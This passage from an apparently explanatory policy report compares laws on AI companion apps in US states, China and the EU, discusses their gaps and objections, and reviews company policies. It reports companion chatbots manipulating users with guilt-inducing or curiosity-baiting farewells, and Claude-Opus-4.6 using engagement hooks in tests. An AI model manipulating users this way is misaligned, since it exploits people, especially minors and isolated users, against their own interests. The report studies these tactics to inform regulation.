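| California SB 243, since January 2026 | Break reminder every 3 hours | None | Users known to be minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Break reminder every 3 hours | No rewards meant to maximize time; no guilt at goodbyes | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
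| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | AI notice every 3 hours, or hourly for minors | No prompts to return for companionship; no guilt at goodbyes | Minors, except for the 3-hour notice | Actual damages, which a court may triple |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | 1 hour a session and 2 hours a day by default | Notifications off by default; no discouraging of breaks | Minors, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine age | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
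| China, since July 2026 | Reminder after 2 hours (in the 2025 draft) | No inducing of dependence or addiction | All users, with extra limits on romance for children | Warnings, then suspension of service (in the 2025 draft) |
| EU AI Act, in stages since February 2025 | AI notice unless obvious | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | All users | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

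Washington's law sets no fixed sum per violation, so its penalties look weaker, but they also include court orders and legal fees, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). California's new penalties could outweigh the gain from a retention feature. If a forbidden notification earned a company $10 per child, a $5,000 penalty would make it unprofitable once the chance of paying exceeded one in 500.

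### Gaps in the new laws

The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues provides real dialogue for testing these laws. Oregon forbids answering a minor's goodbye with simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or with any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy. "I exist solely for you, remember?" clearly breaks this rule, and "You're leaving already?" might. But "before you go, I want to say one more thing" appeals to curiosity, so it is probably legal unless a court counts the promised secret as a reward. Washington's ban on statements designed to discourage breaks and California's similar clause are more likely to cover this tactic, which was the most effective in the experiments. In his interview with Karpas, De Freitas called tactics that people fail to notice "particularly pernicious" and suggested that regulators define which of them are acceptable.

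Read literally, California's timetable also leaves minors with neither the old break-reminder rule nor its replacement for six months. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three-hour break reminder, and *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) gives the new statute's effective date as January 1, 2027. The replacement duties do not begin until July 1.

SB 1119 also requires independent audits, the only measure that would regularly bring an outsider into the company. But operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so the first audits will mostly examine very large companies such as Meta and OpenAI. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, would fall far below the threshold, with revenue of about $64 million a year at its August 2026 rate.

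Finally, an operator that excludes minors faces almost none of these duties. Many companies may find this cheaper than building a gentler product for minors, and adults would still get only the standard app. The US laws compared here require operators to notify adults that they are talking to AI, but do not protect them from reward schedules or guilt appeals.

### China and the European Union

China's rules cover adults. Under the regulations that took effect on July 15, 2026, AI services may not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction", in the translation quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. Companion services also have to undergo safety evaluations. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required an easy way to leave, barred providers from obstructing users who wanted to go,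 and required the service to stop when the user asked. These requirements are much clearer than a ban on inducing dependence, which a regulator would have to detect over months.

The EU's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024, prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion that pressured a suicidal user to stay away from her family might well be prohibited. Delaying an adult's bedtime by a minute would override her decision but almost certainly wouldn't cause enough harm to be prohibited. Since August 2026, the act has also required that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

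The European Commission has said the Digital Fairness Act is meant to target dark patterns and addictive design, and it has scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties on companion apps yet.

### What companies promise

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. It said its goal was not "to hold your attention, but to help you use it well", and that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. But it said it also tracks another measure of engagement, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness.

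OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should not pursue revenue for the company as a goal of their own. An October 2025 revision added a section on respecting users' ties to other people and not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution, a similar document published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good and not out of compulsion. It says that whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection, a test very close to the idea of autonomy in Frankfurt and Dworkin.

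The models don't always follow the aims in these documents. In the EUDAIMONIA tests, for example, Claude-Opus-4.6 used engagement hooks. The newer models from both companies did better overall, but the tests can't show whether the written policies were the reason.

Character.AI imposed firmer limits in late 2025, when it capped teenagers' open-ended chat at two hours a day, lowered the cap over several weeks and then removed such chat for them. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off its memory. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119, which is unsurprising because California will require similar limits.

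### Do reminders and limits work?

A reminder every three hours will rarely appear. Character.AI's users averaged about 120 minutes a day in 2026, so someone with typical use would never see one. If a pause resets the timer, neither would a girl who chats for an hour before school, an hour after it and two hours at night. Gluck points out that California's law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction or how long a pause must be to end one. Washington's hourly notice for minors will reach many more people, but it only repeats that the chatbot is artificial, without suggesting a break.

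No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in a companion app. The European Commission examined a comparable tool, TikTok's screen-time prompts, and concluded in preliminary findings in February 2026 that they were too easy to dismiss to help users much. TikTok can contest these findings.

Mandatory limits also have a mixed record. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a reduction among children. Children can also get around limits by borrowing an adult's account or moving to another service. California's two-hour limit applies separately to each operator, so a teenager using companion apps from three companies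 could chat for six hours a day without any company breaking the rule.

The best evidence supports limits that people choose for themselves, like those that reduced phone use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. None of the US laws in the table requires companion apps to offer adults optional limits, although these would do more for user autonomy than another notice.

### Objections to regulation

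Michal Luria told Karpas that very few people fail to realize they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The Day study and Chen and Hiniker's interviews support her. Thongbue Wongbandue's death is a reason not to abandon disclosure, but the notice on his screen didn't help him. Washington's law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. A similar rule for adults would address his case much better than a timer.

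A more serious objection is that restrictions may take comfort away from isolated people. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against cutting children off from beneficial tools and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that the new state bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". The objection is weak against a ban on guilt-inducing farewells, which leaves every comforting conversation available, but stronger against California's default settings. A 17-year-old who can't talk to his parents may value a companion that remembers what he told it last week, yet he can't turn this feature on without them. The trial evidence doesn't show that memory harms people, at least over a month of short chats, so this default is mainly a precaution.

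Companies may also struggle to apply a ban on manipulation when a model writes new text each time. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects to vague definitions and calls for objective requirements that a company can test. Some terms do seem too vague to apply consistently. Washington bans "excessive praise" intended to foster attachment, but reasonable people could disagree about whether almost any compliment is excessive. The benchmarks' AI judges had similar trouble agreeing on what counts as an engagement hook. Gluck adds that Oregon's limits on what a chatbot may express could raise First Amendment concerns.

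The difficulty is smaller for features outside the conversation. A regulator can check whether notifications are off by default and whether a session ends after an hour. For dialogue, the laws require reasonable measures rather than perfection, and a company can measure how well its precautions work. Suppose it sends its chatbot 200 varied goodbyes and gets no guilt appeals. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 in every 100,000 goodbyes. A larger test would narrow this range. A regulator could ask for the results, set a maximum rate and repeat the test with goodbyes the company hasn't seen.
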